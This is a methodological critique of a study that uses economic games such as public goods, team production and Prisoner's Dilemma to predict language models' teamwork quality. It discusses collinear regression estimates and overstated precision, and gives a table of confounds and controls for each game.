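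The shared resource game makes this more puzzling, because it is a public goods game with an MPCR of 0.3 in different words. Ten players share 100 tokens and can take up to 10 each, and the program triples what is left and splits it equally. Each token a player leaves therefore costs that player 1 and returns 0.3 to everyone. Taking less goes with higher accuracy and lower quality, the reverse of the pattern for contributing more, even though the two should predict the same results.

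Overlap between the measures may explain some of these signs. The two shared resource games are nearly the same, yet their estimates for quality are +0.651 and −0.520, both very large on a scale from 0 to 1. Regressions often produce large estimates with opposite signs when two predictors are closely related, and then only the combined effect is informative. A model one standard deviation higher on both games would score 0.131 higher on quality.

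In the team production game, players invest by withdrawing units from a shared pool. The abstract says that models that invest in team production write better reports, but the models that withdrew more wrote worse reports. Withdrawing less isn't clearly more cooperative, because a group's output is the product of its members' contributions. If everyone withdraws the same whole number of units, the project fails if that number is below 6.

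The intervals around the estimates are also too narrow. Each model has the same game scores in every condition, so the estimates for six game measures and five other model characteristics rest on 41 independent cases. The published equation has no term for other differences between models and treats the 3,473 combinations of model and condition as separate evidence.

Using games to predict teamwork would save time, because playing all six takes about 1.5 minutes and one team project takes 10.4 minutes. A convincing test would fit the regression to some models and predict the results of the others. A general score for cooperation would depend heavily on which games it included, since play was close to the best group outcome in 64% of cases in the weakest-link game but only 2.4% in the public goods game.

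### Choosing a game and a control

The best game depends on the trait a researcher wants to measure, and each game needs a control for the most likely alternative explanation.

| Game | What it isolates | Main confound | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | Beliefs about others' reasoning | Recall of familiar numbers | Change the range and p, and state what the others are likely to guess |
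| One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Willingness to give up points for one partner | Unstated goal; recall of the textbook answer | State the goal, shuffle the options and include payoffs that make cooperation dominant |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Reciprocity and forgiveness | Different opponents | Use the same scripted partners for every model, including one that defects once |
| One-shot public goods game | Willingness to give to a group | Wording; choosing the middle of the scale | Ask for a contribution at each level of the others' giving, in several wordings |
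| Repeated public goods game | Response to a group's behaviour over time | Groups made up of copies of one model | Show an invented history in which contributions fall |
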